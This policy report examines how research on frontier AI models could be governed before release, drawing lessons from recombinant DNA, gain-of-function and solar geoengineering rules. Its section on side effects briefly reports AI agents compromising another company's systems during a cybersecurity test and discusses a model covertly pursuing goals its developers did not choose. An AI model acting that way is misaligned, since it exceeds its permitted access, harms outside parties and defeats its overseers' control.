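# Governing Research into Powerful AI Capabilities Before Their Side Effects Are Understood

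## What counts as AI capability research, and where could it be governed?

AI capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. It includes larger training runs, better learning algorithms and new ways for a model to write code or operate other software. Safety research aims to make the systems more reliable, easier to supervise or harder to misuse. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer and more useful. But most proposals to limit AI research depend on telling them apart.

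Governments usually regulate a technology when it reaches the market. For pathogen experiments and solar geoengineering (proposed methods of cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight), funders and authorities have set rules for the research itself, because an experiment can do harm, or people can use its results, before anyone understands the side effects. The question of whether to treat AI the same way mainly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Pre-deployment research on these models consists of the design, training, testing and internal use that take place before outsiders can use them.

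### The stages of a frontier model

| Stage | Who decides today | What a rule could attach to |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors, company boards, public grant-makers | A grant, or a company's research spending |
| Chips | Chip makers, cloud providers, governments that control exports | A shipment, or a large purchase of computing power |
| Pretraining | The developer's leadership | A training run |
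| Reinforcement learning | The developer | A training run and the computing environment around it |
| Evaluation | The developer, with outside testers it invites | A test result |
| Internal deployment | The developer | An internal use |
| Publication | Researchers, their employer, journals and conferences | A paper, code or a model's weights |
| Release | The developer, and in some cases a regulator | A product, or a customer's access to it |

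Companies pay for frontier training mostly out of investment and revenue, so conditions on public grants seldom apply to it. A law can still use a company's revenue or spending to determine whether it is covered. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Governments can also regulate the hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such restrictions limit who can train a large model, but not what they train.

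In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict data. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports Amodei saying in 2024 that this stage alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. The start of pretraining is an unusually clear place for a rule, because the run has a date, a budget and a site. Anthropic acted at this point when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work (making models behave as intended) and to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a system operates. The drawback of acting this early is that reviewers cannot test the new model and have only earlier models, forecasts and the developer's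 precautions to assess.

For OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the later stages have known dates. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, some of which involve running code or using tools connected to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced a two-week pause in this kind of training for the latest models the company intended to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. No regulator ordered the pause, and OpenAI gave as one reason that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

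OpenAI was evaluating Astra in the same weeks. On August 7, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability. "Critical" is a capability threshold in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, meaning a defined level of ability at which a developer must meet further safety conditions. By September 1, further tests had persuaded the company that Astra met the threshold, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra and published its *Safety overview* (2026). A small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber capabilities first.

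The stages can overlap. On August 28, OpenAI restarted its large RL run for future versions of Astra, before it had released the first version. A law that applied "before release" would have to specify which version's release it covered.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an unreleased model for its own work, and it can begin long before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. When a developer uses a model for AI research, the model helps build its successor. With no human involvement, this becomes full recursive self-improvement.

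A company may publish a method years before a product uses it, or never publish it. For commercial reasons, companies already withhold much of what a publication rule would cover. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets". Publishing a model's weights is a much larger step than publishing a paper, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

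### Why product rules come late

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in current AI law to three assumptions that legislators took from product regulation: development ends before deployment begins, risk comes from external use, and duties start at market entry. A company that uses its best model only internally can fit none of these assumptions. The proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, directs evaluators to look for loss-of-control scenarios, but Kwon and Casper read its enforcement provisions as applying only once a developer releases a system externally.

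An internal system also generates none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" even though the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them.

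Product regulation doesn't have to work this way. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Legislators could write similar rules for AI. Another option is to regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a trigger based on training compute goes out of date quickly, partly because a system's abilities now also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Duties placed on a large developer would apply at every stage, without needing a product to trigger them. Someone would still have to decide what the developer must do at each stage, such as before a training run or an internal use.

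### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its standard form in 1980. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he wrote that early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This later difficulty is largely political, because as a technology spreads, it gains users, investors and workers with an interest in keeping it as it is.

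For AI, the dilemma applies both to the industry and to each model. The industry is well into the late phase, with large revenues and many dependent businesses. A single model still has an early phase, in which stopping means a delay of some weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. But such a delay is a small loss compared with withdrawing a model on which customers already rely. Evaluation during the early phase can also reveal some harms, as it did with Astra, which eases the dilemma for harms that tests can detect.

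Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* is widely cited but has also drawn a fair amount of correction. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews four decades of experience and concludes that Collingridge's dilemma is real but often manageable. One of the more manageable categories it identifies is risk from scientific research itself, as with recombinant DNA, altered influenza viruses and high-energy particle colliders. Very little was known about the risks in those cases, but control was strong because public agencies funded much of the work, reviewers examined proposals in advance, and the researchers formed small, closely connected communities. The article acknowledges that luck may have contributed to the good outcomes.

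It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI. The article's case for controlling research relies on public funding, which plays a minor part in training frontier models. The article also lists artificial intelligence among "weakly defined" technologies, whose names each cover so many activities that rules tend to miss their target. But AI does resemble the well-managed cases in that only a few companies train frontier models. The article attributes part of nuclear power's safety record to a similar concentration among a small number of competent operators.

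Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to stay correctable, and that he preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI relies on a few very large units, and he would have found that concentration less reassuring. It lets a regulator easily find the handful of sites that matter, but it also makes stopping work at any one of them very expensive.

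Early rules can also be corrected. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature regulation could be badly designed and that research on AI risk may take decades to mature. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often, much as they do with software. This reduces the harm from acting before the risks are understood, provided that companies revise their commitments in response to evidence and do not simply relax them when they become inconvenient. Frequent revision is especially hard for legislatures because of what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

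### Four kinds of unknown side effect

Side effects here are harms that the researchers did not intend and that are unknown or poorly measured at the time of the research. They fall into four kinds, and a rule that addresses one may not address another.

Research accidents happen when a model being trained or tested takes harmful actions that no one asked for. In one 2026 case, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* discusses a more deliberate version, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not choose. Research accidents are the closest AI equivalent to an escape from a laboratory, and only rules that apply before release can prevent them.

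Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. OpenAI treats it separately from unauthorised actions by the model, which it notes are a danger during internal development as well as after release. Most misuse happens once outsiders have access, so limits on who may use a product can prevent much of it. The case for restricting the research itself is stronger where the result is hard to contain, for instance where a developer plans to publish the weights.

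Such limits can fail if weights are stolen or methods spread. An intruder who copies the weights has the model without its access controls, and a departing employee may take a training method to a competitor. The risk begins as soon as there is something worth stealing, which is why Anthropic cited the security of its weights as a reason to delay pretraining, well before there was a product.

Wider effects on society include changes to jobs, politics and the balance of power between states. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that general-purpose capabilities are the hardest to assess in advance, because their effects depend on how people and institutions react to them. No laboratory test measures that reaction, so Collingridge's dilemma applies almost fully to this last kind of effect. A limit on research that is justified by social effects alone will therefore have the weakest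 evidence behind it.

### The arguments and the instruments

Moral hazard is one of three recurring arguments for limits. It means taking more risk because someone else bears the consequences, or because one expects a remedy. A developer has reason to move too fast if it keeps the profits from a stronger model while the public bears most of the possible harm, or if it counts on safety researchers to fix problems later.

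The argument from unilateral action is that any one of several companies can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone and harmful projects go forward too often. This pattern is known as the unilateralist's curse.

Under the precautionary argument, a lack of proof of harm is not a reason to withhold protection, so a regulator does not have to wait for a disaster before restricting a training run.

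The main reply to all three is that people learn about side effects through research. Amodei has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and OpenAI kept smaller training runs going during its hold to observe how its models behaved. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but it gives less support to building the next, larger model. Amodei made the remark while arguing for a slower pace, so that researchers could learn more from existing models.

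The available policy tools range roughly from mild to strict. Disclosure rules require developers to report what they are doing. Anthropic's June proposal, for instance, would require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days.

Review adds an outside judgment. One form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent party typically reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The paper suggests that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics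 think they create false assurance. Another form is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has continuing access inside the company, close to that of an employee.

Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without prior permission. Amodei's proposal of November 30, 2026 comes close to licensing, since regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

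Thresholds are hard to place on the scale because their severity depends on what crossing them requires of a developer, which might be filing a report or stopping. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply before training but is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, while one based on capability is tied directly to what the model can do but is hard to apply before training.

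A moratorium stops a kind of research for a set time or until someone meets a condition, and it can be quite narrow. Amodei regards a general halt to AI development as neither practical nor desirable, but he has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. During those 14 days, it may use the new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, so it will have to decide whether each project counts as safety work.

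## What did moratoria and funding rules achieve in biology?

Since 1974, biologists have tried most of these tools, from voluntary halts to a ban on funding. The oldest case, recombinant DNA, ended in rules that most scientists came to accept. The rules for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous have changed repeatedly since 2012 and are still changing. Scientists asked for restraint on "mirror life" when it was still impossible to build such an organism.

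### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside a bacterium. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The bacterium usually used for the copying was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked Berg what would happen if altered bacteria escaped and colonised people. Nobody knew, and he postponed the experiment.

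In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins, and the other would copy the DNA of tumour-causing or other animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have complied. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the halt had a planned end and lasted only about seven months.

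That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The participants, most of them biologists, agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments they judged riskier. They combined physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, with biological containment, which meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The organisers kept deliberate misuse and wider social effects off the agenda, and critics have faulted Asilomar for this ever since.

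In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Laboratories now use a similar scale of biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, level 2 for agents of moderate risk, and level 3 for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, which often have no treatment. Staff handle these in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits.

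NIH enforced the guidelines through funding. Compliance is a condition of its awards, and the guidelines apply to institutions that it supports (NIH, 2026). Private companies could ignore them, although many chose to follow them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, mainly because of evidence about the risks, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to low levels of containment. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Others showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. Years of work with the technique had also produced no known illness.

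The design of the rules made it easier to act on this evidence. The rules set each experiment's containment level according to its estimated risk, so NIH could lower the level when the estimate fell and keep the rest of the system. It could do so without asking Congress because the rules were funding conditions, not a statute. Many people who wanted the rules relaxed stood to gain from the change, including the founders of the first biotechnology companies, but experiments could test the particular fears they wanted to set aside. Nobody learned how well the rules would have worked against a hazard that turned out to be real.

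The guidelines are still in force. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, laboratories have 30 days to report most significant problems, but they must report some accidents immediately. This applies to accidents that clearly expose someone at containment level 2, and also to possible exposures at levels 3 and 4.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the 1976 rules. Those rules apply to a technique, so a natural virus can fall outside them even if it is more dangerous than an engineered one. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

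### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The research discussed here involves properties that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way more easily. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a lab, or that someone might use the published papers to recreate it.

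| Measure | Who had to comply | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium on H5N1 transmission work | Researchers who agreed to it | January 2012 to January 2013 |
| US funding pause | Applicants for federal money; the government asked existing grantees to stop voluntarily | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| Review framework for enhanced pathogens | Projects seeking money from the US health department | December 2017 to May 2025 |
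| 2024 policy on dual-use research | Federally funded institutions | Took effect on May 6, 2025; superseded almost at once |
| Executive Order 14292 | Recipients of federal funding, including those abroad | From May 5, 2025 |
| Policy for stopping high-risk research | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | From July 20, 2026 |

About 40 flu researchers began the 2012 moratorium as a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. Both ferret papers appeared in full during it. The pause gave governments time to discuss safety conditions but did not settle whether the experiments were worth their risk.

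The 2014 pause followed a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to live anthrax. It covered work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Francis Collins, then NIH's director, saying that the agency had funded such studies because they helped it assess which viruses might cause a pandemic. When the pause ended, Collins said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted 10 of them. Meanwhile, a government advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

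The framework that replaced the pause sent the riskiest proposals to a panel in the health department. By early 2023, the panel had reviewed three projects. The number may be low because few scientists proposed such work, or because funders failed to refer it.

The government then introduced a much broader policy in 2024, which, according to COGR, an association of research universities, "vastly expands" the agents and types of experiment that need review. It was never properly tested, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the policy took effect, and NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 7, 2025 withdrew the agency's instructions for applying it.

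The order began a new pause, to last until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of June 18, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended all other such work and allowed no exceptions, unlike the 2014 pause. The White House had promised the new restrictions within a few months, according to Reason (2025), but did not issue them until July 2026.

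The result is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy prohibits work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also significantly harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent.

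Research that could "potentially" produce one of these outcomes can still get federal money after review:

1. The lead scientist assesses the project and signs a statement of the result.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five members, weighs the risks and benefits and helps to write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A national panel, independent of the agency paying for the work, decides whether the project falls under the prohibition. It has 90 days, where practicable, to send its recommendation to the funder.

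The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no concern. If a project unexpectedly appears to cross the threshold, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report this can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences funding.

The pause continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17, and another gave them 180 days, into January 2027. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included no such guidance from NIH and still listed the projects as paused. By then, the temporary suspension had lasted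 more than 18 months.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Natural amino acids are left-handed and DNA is right-handed (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some molecules, which could serve as unusually stable drugs. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules, but nobody can make one yet.

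In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They warned that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that keep bacterial populations down might be unable to attack it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They asked funders not to support attempts to create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue.

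No experiment has tested this danger, and the safest test would not involve building the organism. The argument relies on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and some of it is open to dispute. For example, a mirror bacterium could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, which might stop it from spreading. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form and that certain bacteria can live on them.

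Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 addressed the harder question of where research towards mirror cells should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would be useful for making mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In a footnote, the 2026 US policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which bars federal funding for it, but the policy does not name the intermediate steps. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long argued for tighter limits, welcomed the footnote as consistent with what many of the 2024 signatories wanted.

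Within two years, a request from scientists had become a funding rule in one country. But restraint has required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells a mirror organism and few laboratories were trying to build one. Restraint will be harder to maintain if progress on mirror molecules makes it feasible to build a whole mirror cell.

### Do the common criticisms hold?

Vague definitions have caused the most visible trouble. In 2025, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous, then removed those they judged were not. Their superiors called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, including the projects they had removed, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

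Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended awards for tuberculosis research, many of them for basic studies that might lead to new drugs and vaccines. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 under the clause on resistance to treatments or evasion of detection. An NIH letter listed 172 further awards, on various diseases, for possible suspension.

Officials with discretion over a rule can also apply it too leniently. During the 2014 pause, NIH relied on an internal committee to decide which experiments counted as gain-of-function. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the committee's review of a 2016 proposal to test engineered bat coronaviruses. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of this research, so its account is not neutral. But the episode shows how much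 depended on a classification made out of public view.

A fixed list would be clearer, and until 2025 the US relied partly on one. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that the rules on dual-use research required review of seven types of experiment on 15 agents, and that neither SARS nor the virus that causes COVID-19 was among them. Wain-Hobson defends the newer approach on the grounds that no list can anticipate everything researchers will do. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies keep the broad definition but judge projects against published, objective criteria. That would have helped in 2025, when much of the damage arose because NIH suspended projects more than a year before the government created a panel to review them.

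Critics are largely right that funding rules miss privately funded work. According to the US policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. The policy still reaches beyond federal grants, because an institution that accepts any federal life sciences money must check all its projects and report risky ones that others pay for. But a company with no federal funding is only encouraged to comply and warned about its future eligibility. This gap would be far larger in a field that relies mainly on private money, as frontier AI does. Legislation could close it. Musunuri and colleagues note that Canada requires every institution working with pathogens to assess dual-use risks, whoever pays.

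Computer-based design is a second gap. The U.S. Government policy applies once a proposal includes making a dangerous agent, but generally does not cover purely computational work. Chan and colleagues report that scientists have used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. The White House has promised only to monitor this area.

Critics also warn that strict rules push research abroad, where oversight is often weak. Musunuri and colleagues cite an index that found adequate review of work with especially dangerous pathogens in only 1% of countries. Six of the ten countries that published the most COVID-19 research in the first 18 months of the pandemic scored zero on the index's measure of dual-use oversight. These figures show that researchers could avoid scrutiny by moving, but not that many have done so. Funding rules can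 also apply to work abroad, because funders sometimes pay for it. NIH had helped to pay for Fouchier's experiments in the Netherlands, for instance, and the 2026 policy allows risky research abroad only where the funder judges local oversight adequate. The policy cannot restrain a foreign laboratory that has other sources of money.

There is better evidence that rules delay useful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that suspending dozens of grants was slowing the development of treatments and diagnostics. After the 2026 policy appeared, a senior ASM official told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting such research. The exceptions NIH made after 2014 support part of this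 complaint, since they imply that the original pause covered work the agency thought should continue.

Supporters of limits answer that scientists can often get the same knowledge more safely. Musunuri and colleagues describe a system that limits the COVID-19 virus to one round of infecting cells, so researchers can study it at biosafety level 2. They also doubt that collecting animal viruses on a large scale does much to prevent pandemics, and would put more money into watching for new infections in people. These alternatives weaken the case for the riskiest experiments, but they do not help a tuberculosis project that an overbroad definition covers by mistake.

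The 2026 policy allows urgent research to be reviewed within 30 days if agency heads judge that its benefits exceed its risks and that it is critical to national security or to the response to a declared emergency. Other projects must wait for the full process, even if the only question is whether the definition covers them.

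## How is solar geoengineering research governed?

The outdoor experiments that solar geoengineering researchers have proposed are far too small to change the climate, whereas the most disputed experiments in biology could themselves have started an outbreak. Several of the best-known geoengineering experiments still ended early. Opponents objected mainly to what the research might lead to and to the lack of consent.

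The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect a small share of sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet slightly for a time. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes the method as potentially quick and cheap, which is why some people fear that one state might use it alone.

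Scientists understand solar geoengineering's likely effect on average global temperature reasonably well. They are much less sure how it would affect regional rainfall, monsoons, crops and ecosystems, and some regions could benefit while others suffered new harm. The risks also depend on which particle is used. Sulphate, which volcanoes also produce, damages the ozone layer and heats the stratosphere. The Keutsch Group, a Harvard University laboratory, considers the ozone risk fairly well documented but the heating risk poorly understood.

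The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a programme would have to keep replacing them. They would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. If a large programme stopped suddenly after many years, much of the warming it had masked would return within about a decade, which scientists call termination shock. That risk would give governments a strong reason to continue even after bad side effects had appeared, which is an extreme form of the late phase of Collingridge's dilemma.

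### Models, small tests and deployment

Almost all the research so far consists of computer modelling, which poses no physical risk. But the models are simplified, and researchers have never checked some of the numbers in them against measurements from the stratosphere. Small outdoor tests could supply those measurements. In these tests, researchers try out equipment or release perhaps a kilogram of particles, whereas deployment would mean releasing millions of tonnes a year for decades.

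Despite this difference in scale, critics doubt that anyone can keep tests separate from deployment, partly for scientific reasons. A small release can show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but it cannot show the side effects that worry people most, such as changes to the monsoon, because ordinary variation from year to year would hide them. To detect those effects, researchers would need a large release that went on for years, which would be hard to distinguish from deployment.

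The political worry is that money, careers and expertise will build up around a technology until using it seems the natural next step. McLaren and Corry (2021), in *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, call the separation of research from deployment "questionable" and argue that modelling alone can create momentum. Modellers moved from space mirrors to stratospheric particles because the particles had become practical to model, and the growing body of work then helped make particles the standard method. Particles had done badly in an exercise that let experts and stakeholders choose the criteria for comparing options. McLaren and Corry want rules for modelling and social science as well as field experiments.

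Outdoor tests have so far given little support to the idea of a slippery slope from research to deployment, since opponents have stopped several of them. Research can also weaken the case for deployment, for instance by showing that a promising particle damages ozone. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, warn that the slope could also be "too sticky" if bans and procedures created now prevent a choice people later want to make. But universities with no product to sell ran the best-known projects that stopped, so their record is a poor guide to what companies will do.

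### Principles, agreements and bans

No international body has taken charge of this research, and the existing instruments treat small outdoor tests very differently.

| Instrument | Legal force | Position on small outdoor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Principles (2009) | None | Allowed, with disclosure and independent assessment |
| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2010) | Not binding | Exempt under certain conditions |
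| US National Academies' proposal (2021) | Advice to the US government | Allowed where other methods cannot supply the data |
| Proposed non-use agreement (2022) | None unless governments adopt it | Prohibited |
| Tennessee's ban (2024) | State law | Unclear |
| UK ARIA programme rules (2025) | Condition of funding | Allowed after a staged review |

A group of academics drew up the Oxford Principles for a committee of the British House of Commons. They proposed that governments regulate geoengineering as a public good, the public take part in decisions, researchers disclose their plans and publish their results, independent experts assess the impacts, and governance be in place before deployment. Nearly every later expert assessment has repeated these ideas, according to Jinnah and Dove. But the principles don't specify who may approve an experiment or what evidence they need.

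British funders had to answer those questions for SPICE, a project that planned to pump a little water up a hose attached to a tethered balloon. They would release the money for the test only if a panel was satisfied on five criteria, including safety, public engagement and thought about future uses. The lead scientist cancelled the test, partly because of concerns about a patent involving a member of the team. Spraying water was plainly safe, so the safety criteria did little to help resolve the dispute.

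In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. They made an exception for small scientific studies "conducted in a controlled setting", provided the studies are needed to gather specific data and their environmental impact is thoroughly assessed beforehand. Jinnah and Dove reject the common description of the decision as a moratorium because the parties only "invited" restraint. The United States, a centre of the research, is not a party to the convention. It is unclear whether the open stratosphere can count as a controlled setting.

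Later attempts at the United Nations Environment Assembly achieved even less. In 2019, sponsors withdrew a proposal to assess the field. A second such proposal had shrunk to a request for a report on how to collect existing information by the time its sponsors withdrew it in 2024.

The US National Academies recommended a five-year research programme of $100 million to $200 million, with a fifth of the money for social questions. They also recommended "exit ramps", or agreed grounds for ending a line of research, including unacceptable physical, social or geopolitical risks and clear evidence that a technique was unlikely to work. Exit ramps make researchers commit to stopping conditions before their jobs and budgets depend on continuing. However, the proposal had limited influence on who pays. Jinnah and Dove found in 2025 that a patchwork of private organisations still funded most of the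 research.

Supporters of a non-use agreement want governments to stop much earlier. In 2022, a group of mostly European scholars called for no public funding, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment and no support from international institutions, including assessment by the UN's climate science panel. More than 500 people have signed their letter, and African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023. Other scientists replied with open letters in favour of research. Critics object most to the demand against international assessment, because governments would have less information when deciding whether to keep the ban. The European Commission's advisers took a middle position in 2024, recommending a moratorium on deployment with an exemption for responsible outdoor research. This assumes that research and deployment can be kept separate.

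Some governments have introduced bans. Mexico announced a prohibition on large-scale solar geoengineering in January 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets made small releases there without consultation. In 2024, Tennessee prohibited the release of substances "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Legislators in 19 states introduced similar bills in early 2025, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans that year. Many of the bills appear to draw on the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft already secretly spray harmful chemicals. Tennessee's wording might not cover a scientist who released particles only to measure them, but the scientist would be taking a legal risk.

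### The SCoPEx experiment

Harvard researchers first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned to send a balloon with propellers and 600 kilograms of equipment about 20 kilometres up. There it would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, most likely calcium carbonate, the main mineral in chalk. The propellers would mix the particles into a stretch of air about a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. The balloon would then travel back and forth through this air, ideally for more than a day, while instruments measured the particles, the air's chemistry and how the particles scattered light.

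The team wanted to know whether calcium carbonate would damage ozone less and cause less heating than sulphate. Laboratory results were promising, but calcium carbonate does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would react there. The Keutsch Group insisted that this was a scientific experiment and not a test of geoengineering. The group chose a balloon partly because any deployment would probably use aircraft. Key members promised not to file patents, and the Harvard programme that helped fund the research refused anonymous donations. The team saw no significant hazard to people or the environment. If the team used sulphate instead, it would release less than an airliner does in a minute.

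In 2019, Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee to recommend whether the experiment should proceed and on what conditions. The committee had no existing model to follow, so it developed separate reviews of safety, finances, legal compliance and scientific merit, and a process for consulting the public.

The first flight was planned for June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would test the balloon's controls and carry neither particles nor the equipment to release them. The researchers said they had turned to Sweden because no American operator could offer a suitable launch in time. Indigenous organisations later said instead that protests had ended the American plan.

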